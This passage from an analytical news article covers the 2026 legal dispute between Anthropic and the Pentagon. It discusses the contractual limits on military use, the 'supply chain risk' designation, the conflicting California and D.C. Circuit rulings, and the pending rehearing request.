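There is a good case for this principle, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and a supplier that could switch off a missile defence during an attack would be dangerous. But Hegseth's use of "veto" is misleading. An operator's veto stops a particular shot, whereas Anthropic's terms excluded a whole category of use in advance, and nobody at the company could have stopped a shot or even known about it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Amodei drawing a similar distinction between "high-level usage areas" and operational decisions.

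The two sides' stated aims were closer than the dispute suggests. If the Pentagon did not want weapons without human involvement, a contractual ban on them would hardly have restricted it at the time. Its objection makes more sense if it wanted to keep the option for later, or to avoid the precedent of a supplier setting limits. Anthropic said the new wording in the Pentagon's last offer had made "virtually no progress" on preventing either use (Fortune, *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands*, 2026).

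### The court rulings

On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label officials have usually applied to suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes.

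Anthropic won the first case on 27 August, when the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had denied the company a fair process and had unlawfully retaliated against it for criticising the government. The judge also found that the company did not meet the first statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

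The government won the second on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second statute covers the risk that any person may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the law does not require a bad motive.

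According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". But they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. They saw no conflict with the California decision, which concerned a statute that, unlike the one in this case, requires hostile intent.

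The two courts also describe Anthropic's control differently, but both descriptions can be true. The company cannot interfere with a model that the Pentagon is already running, but it can decide through training what the next version will refuse to do. Such a limit helps enforce a promise of restraint because it doesn't depend on the customer's honesty. It is also a danger to a commander who depends on the software in a war, and the D.C. Circuit gave more weight to that danger.

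Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor a risk for enforcing restrictions the government dislikes, even lawful ones applied in good faith. If the ruling stands, a supplier that builds limits into a weapon's software has to consider what it could lose by enforcing them, as well as what the customer could lose by breaking them. The threat of exclusion may deter suppliers from setting such limits at all.

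The ruling may not stand. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even a complete victory would not oblige the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms. The California judge, who ruled for the company on nearly every claim, noted that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.
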